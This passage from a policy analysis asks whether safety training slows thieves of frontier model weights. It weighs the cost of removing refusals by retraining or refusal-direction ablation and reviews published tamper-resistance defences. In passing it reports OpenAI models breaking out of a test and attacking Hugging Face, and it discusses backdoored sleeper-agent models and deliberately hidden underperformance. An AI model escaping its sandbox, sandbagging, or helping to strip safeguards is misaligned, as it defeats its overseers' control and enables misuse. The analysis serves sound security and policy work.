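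| Covert influence campaigns | Often | The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused Anthropic's test tasks |
| Offensive hacking | Often, but it varies by model | Astra refused most cyber jailbreaks, while gpt-oss-120b refused no hacking tasks |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Usually | Before Volkov altered it, the smaller Llama 3 model attempted only 4% of such requests |

Safety training would do almost nothing to stop a state from using a stolen model to write training examples, or from reading the model's full reasoning, which providers often hide from customers. Writing training examples may be one of the most valuable uses for a state that is behind in AI. With the weights on its own machines, it could distil the model without fake accounts or usage limits. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists attempts to extract hidden reasoning among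 the techniques in the agencies' advisory.

In offensive hacking, refusals would be more of a nuisance, though state hackers might avoid some of them because searching a program for flaws looks much the same whether the person asking wants to repair it or attack it. A model is more likely to refuse when the request names a target or asks for working attack code. Frequent refusals would be a serious problem in a long operation where the model acts by itself, and the state would have good reason to remove them.

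Refusals should also matter more to a state trying to start a weapons program than to one that already has laboratories and experienced scientists, because the established state can answer many of the refused questions itself. It might still want a model's help with new research, and refusals there would hinder it most.

A state can keep the original model for research and programming and remove the safety training from a second copy for hacking or weapons work. Any capability lost in the process is then lost only in the second copy. Storing another few terabytes costs very little, although running both copies at once takes more machines.

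### Weights or know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stealing a model's weights with stealing the methods behind them, and claim that a thief can run and retrain stolen weights without further research. This is close to true for a leading state. Its engineers would still need time to remove the model's refusals, but they wouldn't have to discover how.

Stolen know-how is slower to use than stolen weights, but it can be worth more. A thief can adapt a better training method to his own machines and use it to improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on people's judgements of their answers, a technique that now shapes most chatbots. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but if he had the chips, data and engineers to train language models, he could have improved every one he trained.

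Safety training does not slow a state that builds its own model with stolen methods, because the state decides what that model refuses, if anything.

Know-how can also be easier to take than terabytes of weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said an important idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

The weights also lose value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, training a model from scratch to match a stolen one would take an eighth as much computing after two years. A state that wants to catch up and stay level might therefore care more about methods, while one that wants to hack something this year would want the weights.

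### Chips

Lack of computing power is probably the largest obstacle for Chinese developers. In leaked comments to investors reported by Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. The most he could get from Huawei was 16,000, or 8% of that. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

A stolen model would let a state skip that training, so the chip shortage makes theft more attractive. The shortage also limits what the state can do with the model afterwards, though much less severely. If each copy needed 32 Huawei chips, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could run 500 copies at once, and each copy might handle several jobs. The figure of 32 is twice the number of H200s that suits a one-trillion-weight model on long jobs.

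Five hundred copies could do a lot of hacking or analysis, but they wouldn't match the computing power that American companies plan to use for research. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. Moonshot has also run short of computing power. 李 reports that it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions within 48 hours of releasing K3 because demand was close to the limit of its machines.

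The chip supply may be larger than Huawei's output suggests. According to The Insider, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. A state that put stolen weights on rented machines abroad would risk the operator or another government finding them.

Safety training causes none of this shortage. Removing refusals takes relatively few chips. Dombrowski and colleagues used eight GPUs to retrain a model with 405 billion weights. Even if a larger model needed 160, that would be 1% of the 16,000 chips that Liang said Huawei could supply.

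### Unfamiliar hardware and software

Stolen weights may also come from a system built for different chips. An American developer's software might depend on Nvidia GPUs or on chips that only a large cloud company uses. To run the model on Huawei's hardware, engineers would have to rewrite the code for some of the calculations and check that the results still matched. If the owner stored the weights in a number format that the new chips handle badly, the engineers would have to convert them too.

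Only a small part of this work can have anything to do with refusals. Running a model only requires calculating an answer from a prompt. Retraining it also requires calculating backwards through the model, from an error in the answer to a correction in the weights. A state that wanted to remove refusals by retraining would have to get both kinds of calculation working on its chips.

Suppose a team needed eight weeks to get the model running and two more to write the backward calculations for retraining it. Safety training would then add at most two weeks, plus the time to remove it. Refusal-direction ablation would avoid most of that extra work because it doesn't require retraining. A state that planned to train the model further for its own purposes would have to write the backward calculations anyway, so safety training would add almost no delay.

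### Can a state trust a stolen model?

An intelligence service might hesitate to use a rival's model even after getting it to comply, because the owner could have planted a decoy checkpoint or trained the model to behave differently in certain circumstances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth security level includes "canary traps", false information that a company plants to reveal who leaked it. They propose this for design knowledge, but a developer could try something similar with weights.

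The NSA, CISA and FBI already advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Help Net Security notes that companies can also send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. A state whose companies had met such tricks would have reason to distrust stolen weights too. Those companies may also have learned to spot the tricks, since the agencies say the companies test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures.

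Removing refusals might not remove a planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behaviour. There is no public evidence that a leading developer has planted anything similar in its products, but the experiment makes it hard to assume that a short round of retraining would remove such a behaviour from a suspect model.

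The state could buy access to the public product through a reseller, send it and the stolen copy the same questions, and look for systematic differences. This would help to expose a decoy, but wouldn't reveal a hidden behaviour that the product also has. It also wouldn't work well for a research prototype that no customer can use.

Testing the model alone can easily miss a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million set off the hidden behaviour, 100,000 random tests would have about a 10% chance of finding it, and about three million would have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, but someone designing a trap would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

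How much this doubt matters depends on the task. Engineers can test an exploit on an isolated machine and see whether it works. They would find it harder to notice a model giving slightly worse advice about training its successor. A model acting alone inside an enemy's network could do the most damage if it behaved unexpectedly, and it would be outside the isolated system where the state had tested it.

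A stolen model can be risky for the state running it even if nobody planted a trap in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not intend. A state that stole similar weights would have to build its own monitoring, and if it removed the model's refusals carelessly, it might also weaken the model's trained tendency to stay within its instructions.

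Ordinary refusals add little to this doubt, since a holder can see when a model refuses and test whether it has stopped. Quiet underperformance would be harder to detect. If a developer trained a hidden limit like the one Anthropic once planned for Fable 5 into the weights, it could slow a state's AI research, which refusals now do very little to slow.

### States with good spies and few AI engineers

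A state can be very good at recruiting insiders and breaking into networks but have no one who has trained a large model. If it stole a frontier model, it would at first have the same problem as a criminal group with no engineer. This is the kind of state that safety training is most likely to slow.

Such a state would have trouble running the model even before it met a refusal. Huang said that Moonshot doesn't offer private installations of K3 because the model is large and hard to deploy, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. K3 has published documentation, which would make it easier to run than a stolen model without any. Engineers who managed to run such a stolen model would have learned much of what they needed to retrain it.

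A state can also hire engineers more easily than a criminal group can, because it can offer them legal protection, pay for years of work and give them an official reason for doing it. A domestic engineer who objects can't usefully report the project to the police if the government is running it. Foreign specialists are riskier because they might tell their own government, but a state could ask them to help with an open model of similar design and have its own staff apply what they learn to the stolen one.

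It could also share the weights with an ally that has the engineers, but the ally could keep the best version for itself or return one with a hidden behaviour added. A state that didn't trust its ally enough might prefer to run an open model such as Kimi K3, even though K3 did worse than the best American systems in the hacking test that Hadley described.

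## Can safety training be made harder to remove, and whom would that slow?

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove, but no published safeguard would be expensive for a state to remove. The most durable defence is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining. This limits a model's knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons, but doesn't make the model refuse requests in general. Undoing it in a very large stolen model might cost about $60,000 to $500,000, on the assumptions given below. That expense would matter to a criminal group but hardly to an intelligence agency.

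### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method in which the developer repeatedly attacks its own model during training. The team first gave a model an ordinary safeguard. They then simulated 64 steps of harmful retraining, where each step makes one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples, and measured how much of the safeguard was left. They used the result to adjust the original weights so that a similar attack would remove less of the safeguard, and repeated this cycle up to 750 times.

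Each adjustment tries to make the following total as small as possible:

total = a × (success of the simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

In the biology experiment, a was 4 and b was 1. A change that cut the first quantity by 0.1 and raised the second by 0.3 would count as an improvement, because 4 × 0.1 is more than 1 × 0.3, so the method can give up a good deal of ability in exchange for resistance.

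The defense also depended on how the team measured the attack's success. When the team trained the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous material eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

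Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly by measuring what the model knew. They used the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but not dangerous themselves. They ran 26 attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, and the attacks usually lasted 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

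| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

These are good results against the attacks the team chose. With the best of the older methods, the model recovered to 61.3% in biology. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and its resistance varied with the kind of attack.

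The results for refusals were much weaker. After five kinds of attack, a model with TAR complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. So even in its inventors' tests, TAR did little to preserve refusals, the safety training a thief would most often want to remove.

Tamirisa and colleagues have also reduced their main claim. In the original abstract, from August 2024, they claimed that the safeguards would survive thousands of steps of retraining. In the current abstract, revised in February 2025, they claim hundreds of steps.

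### Making a model fail when someone retrains it

Another approach is to assume that a holder will retrain the model and try to make the retraining ruin it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one such method, SEAM. Its developers train the model so that any adjustment that improves its harmful answers makes its ordinary answers worse.

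A model with only two weights might get better at harmful answers by moving them in the direction (1, 0), and better at ordinary work by moving them in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. The negative sign means that the two aims conflict, and a small step towards harmful answers undoes about 0.8 of the ordinary ability that an equal step towards ordinary work would add. SEAM pushes this number towards −1, where the two directions are exactly opposite.

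If the trap worked, a holder who retrained the model to remove its refusals would end up with one that complied with every request but was useless for all of them. That would deter even a rich holder, since money does not directly restore lost ability. But the trap depends on retraining, so a holder who removes the refusals another way may never set it off.

### How these defences did in other people's tests

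Casper and colleagues reviewed other researchers' tests of defences against harmful retraining and put the best confirmed resistance at only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training lasted for dozens of steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

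Results were similar on TAMPERBENCH, which excludes any attack that reduces a model's ability by more than 10%. Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model that its inventors released and found that its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

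The team also applied seven defences to each of three models with eight billion weights. None of the defences withstood full-strength attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Down from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on the other two | Large in the version its inventors released |
| SDD, a self-degrading defence | Within 0.04 of the undefended models in the two cases reported | Attacked models kept at least 90% of their score |
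| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |
| Booster, CRL and RSN-Tune | Within 0.04 of the undefended models in the two cases reported | Varied |

Attackers who retrained the SDD model made it nearly as harmful as an undefended one, and it lost no more than a tenth of its measured ability. This result is particularly discouraging for self-degrading models, because retraining was supposed to ruin them.

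Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the strong attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence. Such defences could therefore protect a company that accidentally includes some bad data when retraining a model for ordinary work, but a thief who wants to remove the refusals would have no reason to use the weaker attack.

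Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against known attacks that don't retrain the model. The table shows how often an eight-billion-weight Llama model gave a harmful answer before and after the more effective of these attacks.

| Set of harmful requests | Undefended model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
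| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. It also failed to make the attack backfire, since the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% after the attack. TAR held up better, but the TAR model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

These rates overstate how often a single altered copy would answer, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions answered it. They also report a second, higher figure for TAR on HarmBench, 77%, from what they describe as the same search, so TAR's true resistance on that set is unclear.

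The team then built its own defence against the attack in the table. Used alone, it cut that attack's success rate on one Llama model from 99% to 65%, but retraining still succeeded about 77% of the time, as often as before. When the defence was combined with TAR, the attack in the table succeeded 67% of the time and retraining 43%. Combining defences can therefore increase protection, but an attacker will still get many harmful answers from a model protected by both.

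A company that used TAR would also have a worse product from the first day, giving up 20 points on MMLU to protect weights that might never be stolen. In a competitive market, that probably rules out TAR in its present form for a frontier model, however well it protects the safety training.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

The defences described so far are meant to block access to knowledge that the model already has. Filtering removes the material from the training data before the model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to dangerous biology.

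The filter first checks each document for listed terms and keeps those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of documents. In the fuller version, a small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining set.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $7,900 at $2.74 an hour for each GPU.

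O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on biology papers of the kind they had removed. The models still substantially resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps and about 300 million word fragments, more than ten times what the competing defences withstood. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They left TAR out of the comparison because it needed a lot of computation and was hard to run reliably, and because other researchers had found that it held up poorly against retraining and made the model less fluent.

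There are reasons for caution about the 10,000 steps. The people who built the filter also ran the tests, and Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering. The models were small, had no instruction training, and answered only multiple-choice questions. The team also stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology questions, so even that model was not an expert. Larger models may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

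Filtering also works poorly for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on any particular fact. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a filter could separate offensive from defensive knowledge. To filter a model like Astra, whose most serious known danger is in cybersecurity, a developer might have to remove much of what makes it useful to programmers.

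### Copies that filtering reaches

A thief can avoid TAR or SEAM by stealing a checkpoint saved before the developer applied it. Filtering the pretraining data is harder to avoid, because the base model, the helpful-only version and the released product all come from the same pretraining, so material the developer left out is missing from all of them.

In the illustrative mix of thefts used earlier, the thief got a safety-trained copy 68% of the time. A filter would affect the thief every time, provided the developer had no unfiltered version of the model. Insiders would lose most of their advantage, since they could no longer avoid the safeguard by choosing which file to steal.

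That condition may not always hold. O'Brien and colleagues had to train an unfiltered model to measure their filter's effect, and a company might do the same, though probably with a smaller model. The company might also keep an unfiltered version for approved biologists.

The filtered models can still use information that somebody gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the models did well on questions that the abstract answered. Casper therefore went further than the experiments when he said, in a University of Oxford announcement of the research, that removing the knowledge from the start left the model with no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after more training.

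Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Holders differ in how much of the missing knowledge they can supply. A state weapons laboratory has its own scientists and archives, so it could supply much of it. A novice may not know which papers matter, and a model that knows nothing about the field may not be good at finding them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at searching the web for technical answers. They think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. If so, filtering, like refusals, slows the novice more than the state, but it does so for longer and from more starting points.

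### Giving false answers once the refusals are gone

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the holder will succeed in removing the refusals, so he trained models to refuse dangerous requests as usual but to give fluent, wrong answers after someone edits the refusals out. A typical false answer would keep most of a procedure intact and change one detail that the procedure can't work without.

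To produce this behaviour, Russinovich, of Microsoft Azure, simulated the removal of refusals during training. He rewarded the model for false answers while the simulation was on, and for refusing harmful requests and behaving normally on harmless ones while it was off.

A harmless experiment shows that this can work. A model trained to produce a marker phrase only while the edit was being simulated did so in 0.55% of replies before the real edit and 99.98% afterwards. A model trained in the ordinary way produced the phrase in 78.31% of replies before the edit and 0.14% afterwards.

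He then tested the full method on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. An AI model checked each answer for flaws that would make the procedure fail, and human experts audited some of these checks.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 7% | 65% |
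| Qwen3, 14 billion | 19% | 90% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 45% | 73% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 2% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 10% | 51% |

All but the smallest Qwen3.5 model met the standards Russinovich had set in advance. At least 40% of answers had to be fatally flawed after the edit, and the unaltered model could lose no more than two points on a test of school maths. By these measures, the method reduces ability far less than TAR does, although the loss varied between models.

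Even a flaw rate near 50% could wreck a long project. If someone needed five answers, and each independently had a 49% chance of being sound, all five would be sound less than 3% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, all five would be sound once in 100,000 tries. They also could not easily tell which answers to discard.

But the holder can send the same request many times. Russinovich did this and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests to the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model and 62.5% of requests to the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5. Each figure is based on only 24 requests. For someone able to check every critical detail, the figure for the 14-billion-weight model was 42%. Expertise therefore helps more than computing power against this defence, and a state with chemists has both.

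The defence would be less useful against hacking, because a hacker can quickly test an exploit, while a wrong answer about chemistry may waste weeks of laboratory work. Russinovich did not test the defence on hacking.

Theft also creates a problem that a public release doesn't. Russinovich says that the defence fails if the original model is available, and he assumes that the developer keeps that model private. But a thief could steal the original too, and it may be stored near the defended one. An insider who knew about the defence would take the original. An intruder on a research machine could take it by luck, without knowing about the defence.

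The false answers are somewhat dangerous too, because a procedure that fails to make a weapon may still injure the person who tries it or their neighbours. Russinovich does not claim that the false answers are safe, and he writes that a real deployment would need closer control of their content.

### What resistance would have to cost

Suppose, as before, that an attacker starts to hesitate when removing the safety training takes a tenth of his budget. The experiments measure removal in retraining steps, so to compare them with that threshold we need to know how much a step costs.

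Each training step in O'Brien and colleagues' tests processed 16 texts of up to 2,048 word fragments, or at most 32,768 fragments in all. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each fragment. If a stolen model had two trillion weights and used all of them for every fragment, a full step would take about 3.9 × 10^17 calculations. An H100 that did 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish the step in a little over 16 minutes, which would cost about 75 cents at $2.74 an hour.

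At that price, the $70 estimated earlier for one attempt on an undefended model of this size would buy about 93 steps. That roughly matches the dozens of steps that Casper and colleagues report for removing ordinary safety training.

| Tier | A tenth of the budget | Steps that would cost this much |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $100 | About 130 |
| OC2 | $1,000 | About 1,300 |
| OC3 | $100,000 | About 130,000 |
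| OC4 | $1 million | About 1.3 million |
| OC5 | $100 million | About 130 million |

The last row is more than four trillion word fragments, which is on the scale of pretraining a model. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try to stop an attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because that attacker could train their own model without safeguards. So it would not be sensible for any defence against retraining to aim at the OC5 threshold.

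### How far the best results reach

This estimate assumes that outsiders have confirmed resistance to at most 500 training steps for defences that developers add after pretraining. One run of that length on the two-trillion-weight model would cost about $375, and 40 runs to find good settings would cost $15,000.

Retraining a model for 10,000 steps to undo filtering would cost about $7,500 for one run and $300,000 for 40. The holder would also need text to retrain it on. O'Brien and colleagues think good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and they cite more than $200,000 as the cost of making the WMDP data and tests. If the data costs between $50,000 and $200,000, the total would range from about $57,500 for one run to $500,000 for 40.

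| Tier | Share of budget, defence added after pretraining | Share of budget, filtering |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 38% to 15 times the budget | 58 to 500 times the budget |
| OC2 | 4% to 1.5 times the budget | 6 to 50 times the budget |
| OC3 | 0.04% to 1.5% | 6% to 50% |
| OC4 | 0.004% to 0.15% | 0.6% to 5% |
| OC5 | Less than 0.002% | 0.006% to 0.05% |

Defences added after pretraining can reach the threshold for OC1 and OC2, but ordinary safety training can also reach it at this size, because the earlier estimate of $2,900 for 40 attempts is more than a tenth of either budget. The added defences make removal more expensive for lone attackers who already struggled to pay for it, but they don't slow any other group.

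Filtering the training data might also slow OC3 groups. Undoing it would take under a tenth of such a group's budget at the low estimate and half at the high estimate. The cost depends mostly on how many training runs the group needs and whether it has to pay for the data. Filtering would matter more to a terrorist group seeking a biological weapon, which might need the missing biology, than to an extortion group, which has no use for it.

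Neither kind of defence reaches OC4 on these figures. Filtering comes closest, and the tests may understate its effect, because the filtered models were still resisting when the tests ended. If a filter held for about 27,000 steps and the attacker needed 40 runs as well as $200,000 of data, the total cost would reach the $1 million threshold. But an organisation of that size could give the model the relevant papers instead and save most of the money.

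Several things could make the estimates too high. If a stolen model used only a tenth of its weights for each fragment, the high estimate for filtering would fall from $500,000 to $230,000, most of which would pay for data. Model size matters even more, since 10,000 steps would cost about $26 on a model with 6.9 billion weights, like those in the experiments. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone can yet make a model resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier.

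The price of data may not remain an obstacle either. A holder pays for a set of documents once and can use it on every model he steals afterwards. If he publishes the documents, the next holder pays only for computing, and if he publishes the retrained model, people who download it pay nothing to restore the missing knowledge.

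## Does a small delay matter?

If a skilled team steals a frontier model, the model's refusals might delay the team by anywhere from a day to a few weeks. That delay prevents harm only if the team would have done harm in that time and can't do it later.

### The case for a cheap obstacle

Some people stop at an obstacle they could have overcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this point to defend releasing open models with filters that anyone can switch off, though it doesn't make the same argument for trained refusals.

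A delay may also give defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the months before open models match closed ones as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems.

Anthropic says it used such a period by first giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which the company published five months after announcing the model, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Even if that took all five months, they found about 67 a day. At that rate, one extra day would let them find about 67 more before an attacker got started, though the flaws would still need to be fixed.

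The Chinese developer Z.ai planned a much shorter delay. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, while selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai evidently thought the delay was worthwhile, but that doesn't show that it prevented any attacks.

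A delay also gives the owner or the police longer to find a thief before he uses the model. If they had a 1% chance of finding him each day, a one-day delay would give them a 1% chance and a 60-day delay a 45% chance. The chance would be close to zero if the thief were an intelligence service working in its own country. After a public leak, catching one holder would not stop the others.

The history of software security offers better evidence that friction can protect people. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic writes that a shortage of people with the expertise to do this used to hold attackers back. The Decoder notes that this slow, specialised work gave defenders time, but AI has now removed most of that advantage.

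### The case against

Each new patch slowed attackers again because experts were scarce, but a thief has to remove a model's refusals only once and can then use the altered model for years.

Removing safety training also takes far less time and money than the theft. An OC4 operation can take a year, and one day of removal work is about 0.3% of that. The thief could practise removal on an open model of similar design while the theft is under way.

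A day's delay may matter more after the theft than before it, because the stolen model loses value as other models improve and the owner may be looking for the thief. This is a fair objection to measuring the delay against the length of the operation, but it is a weak one if the thief has already practised removing the safety training.

RAND calls abuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible" and doesn't list removing the refusals as a prerequisite. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise describes safeguards in the weights as easy to bypass. But it also calls for governments and institutions to prepare before such models become more dangerous, which implies that extra time is valuable.

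Another worry is that a company might spend less on security because it expects refusals to limit the damage from a theft. Even a small lapse in security could cancel the benefit of refusals. For example, if the chance of a theft is 2% a year and refusals reduce the expected harm from each theft by 1%, raising the chance to just over 2.02% would cancel that reduction. These numbers are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that a developer has cut security for this reason.

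People also disagree about whether defenders can use extra time. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used an open model to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls his argument overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They were debating whether to publish powerful models, but the same point applies to a short delay, since a few days may be useful to a security company and nearly useless to a hospital.

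### A simple model of delay

A rough estimate of the benefit is:

harm avoided = rate of harm × length of delay × share of holders slowed

Suppose the holders of a leaked model would together carry out ten successful attacks a day, and refusals delay half of them by one day. The delay prevents 10 × 1 × 0.5, or five, attacks, which is about 0.14% of the 3,650 the holders would otherwise carry out in a year.

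Even this small figure applies only if the holders have a fixed deadline, such as the day defenders finish patching a flaw or the day an open model becomes good enough that nobody needs the stolen one. If the model stays useful for exactly a year after the theft, the holders can't make up a day lost at the start. But if they can continue for an extra day at the end, they still make all 3,650 attacks, and the delay only postpones some of them.

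The formula also leaves out people who give up. Suppose 5% of the holders in the example stop trying when the model refuses, and the stolen model would have been useful to them for 122 days. They would have made 10 × 122 × 0.05, or 61, attacks. That is 12 times as many as the one-day delay prevents, although only a tenth as many people give up as are delayed. The best argument for a small obstacle is therefore that some people never get past it, but this holds only while they can't download a copy from which someone else has removed the safety training.

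Holders who give up would probably have done less harm than average. If 95 amateurs each cause one unit of harm a day and five professionals each cause 100, stopping every amateur would remove 95% of the holders but only 16% of the harm. The share in the formula should therefore be a share of the harm, which is much harder to estimate than a share of the holders.

### One day while a flaw is open

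A one-day delay matters most when defenders are quickly fixing a flaw that attackers already know about. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos published patches for flaws in Windows and Firefox. Mythos first demonstrated an attack on a Windows flaw after 31 minutes. The slowest of the eight full Windows exploits it built took about 5.7 hours.

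Real attackers can also be fast. Digital Today cites one flaw that attackers used 20 hours after its disclosure and another that they used after 9 hours and 41 minutes. A thief who first had to spend a day removing the model's refusals could not have attacked that soon.

How much a one-day delay helps depends on how fast people install the fix. Suppose 10,000 computers have a flaw, and each week their owners patch half of those still exposed. An attacker who starts a day late finds about 9,060 exposed, so the delay has protected about 940 computers. If it takes 90 days to patch half, the same delay protects only about 77. Organisations often patch slowly because they have to test the update and sometimes shut systems down to install it. The defenders who most need extra time therefore gain least from one day, much as Papadatos suggests.

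The flaw also has to be unpatched when the thief tries to use it. Suppose 100 serious flaws appear each year and each takes 30 days to patch. Counting one day of opportunity for each day a flaw is open, the thief has 3,000 over the year. About eight flaws are open on a typical day, so losing one day to refusals loses about eight of the 3,000, which is again about 0.3%. Patching therefore doesn't make an average day more valuable, but it can make a particular day very valuable, for instance to a thief who stole the model to exploit one newly disclosed flaw.

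Several serious security flaws can also appear at once. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. Someone who stole weights during such a period would have more targets, so each day of delay could prevent more harm, although overworked defenders might also get less done each day.

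A thief whose stolen model refuses a request may be able to use another model instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a controlled test of this kind of work on its page *Open-weight models*. In the test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Refusals in a stolen model would delay the thief only on flaws that an open model could not exploit.

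### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model keeps its advantage over open ones for months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's overall index of ability was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI estimated that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI gives the network results less weight because it used fewer of these tests. The networks also lacked active defenders, so a good score doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded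 company.

AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in its tests of models from most of 2025. But the gap may have stopped shrinking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. His method differs from AISI's, so the two figures don't prove that the gap grew again.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they trail closed models by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that most people who download the strongest open model can't run it. But many of them couldn't run a stolen frontier model either. The newest figures are from December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared new open models with earlier closed ones.

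| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
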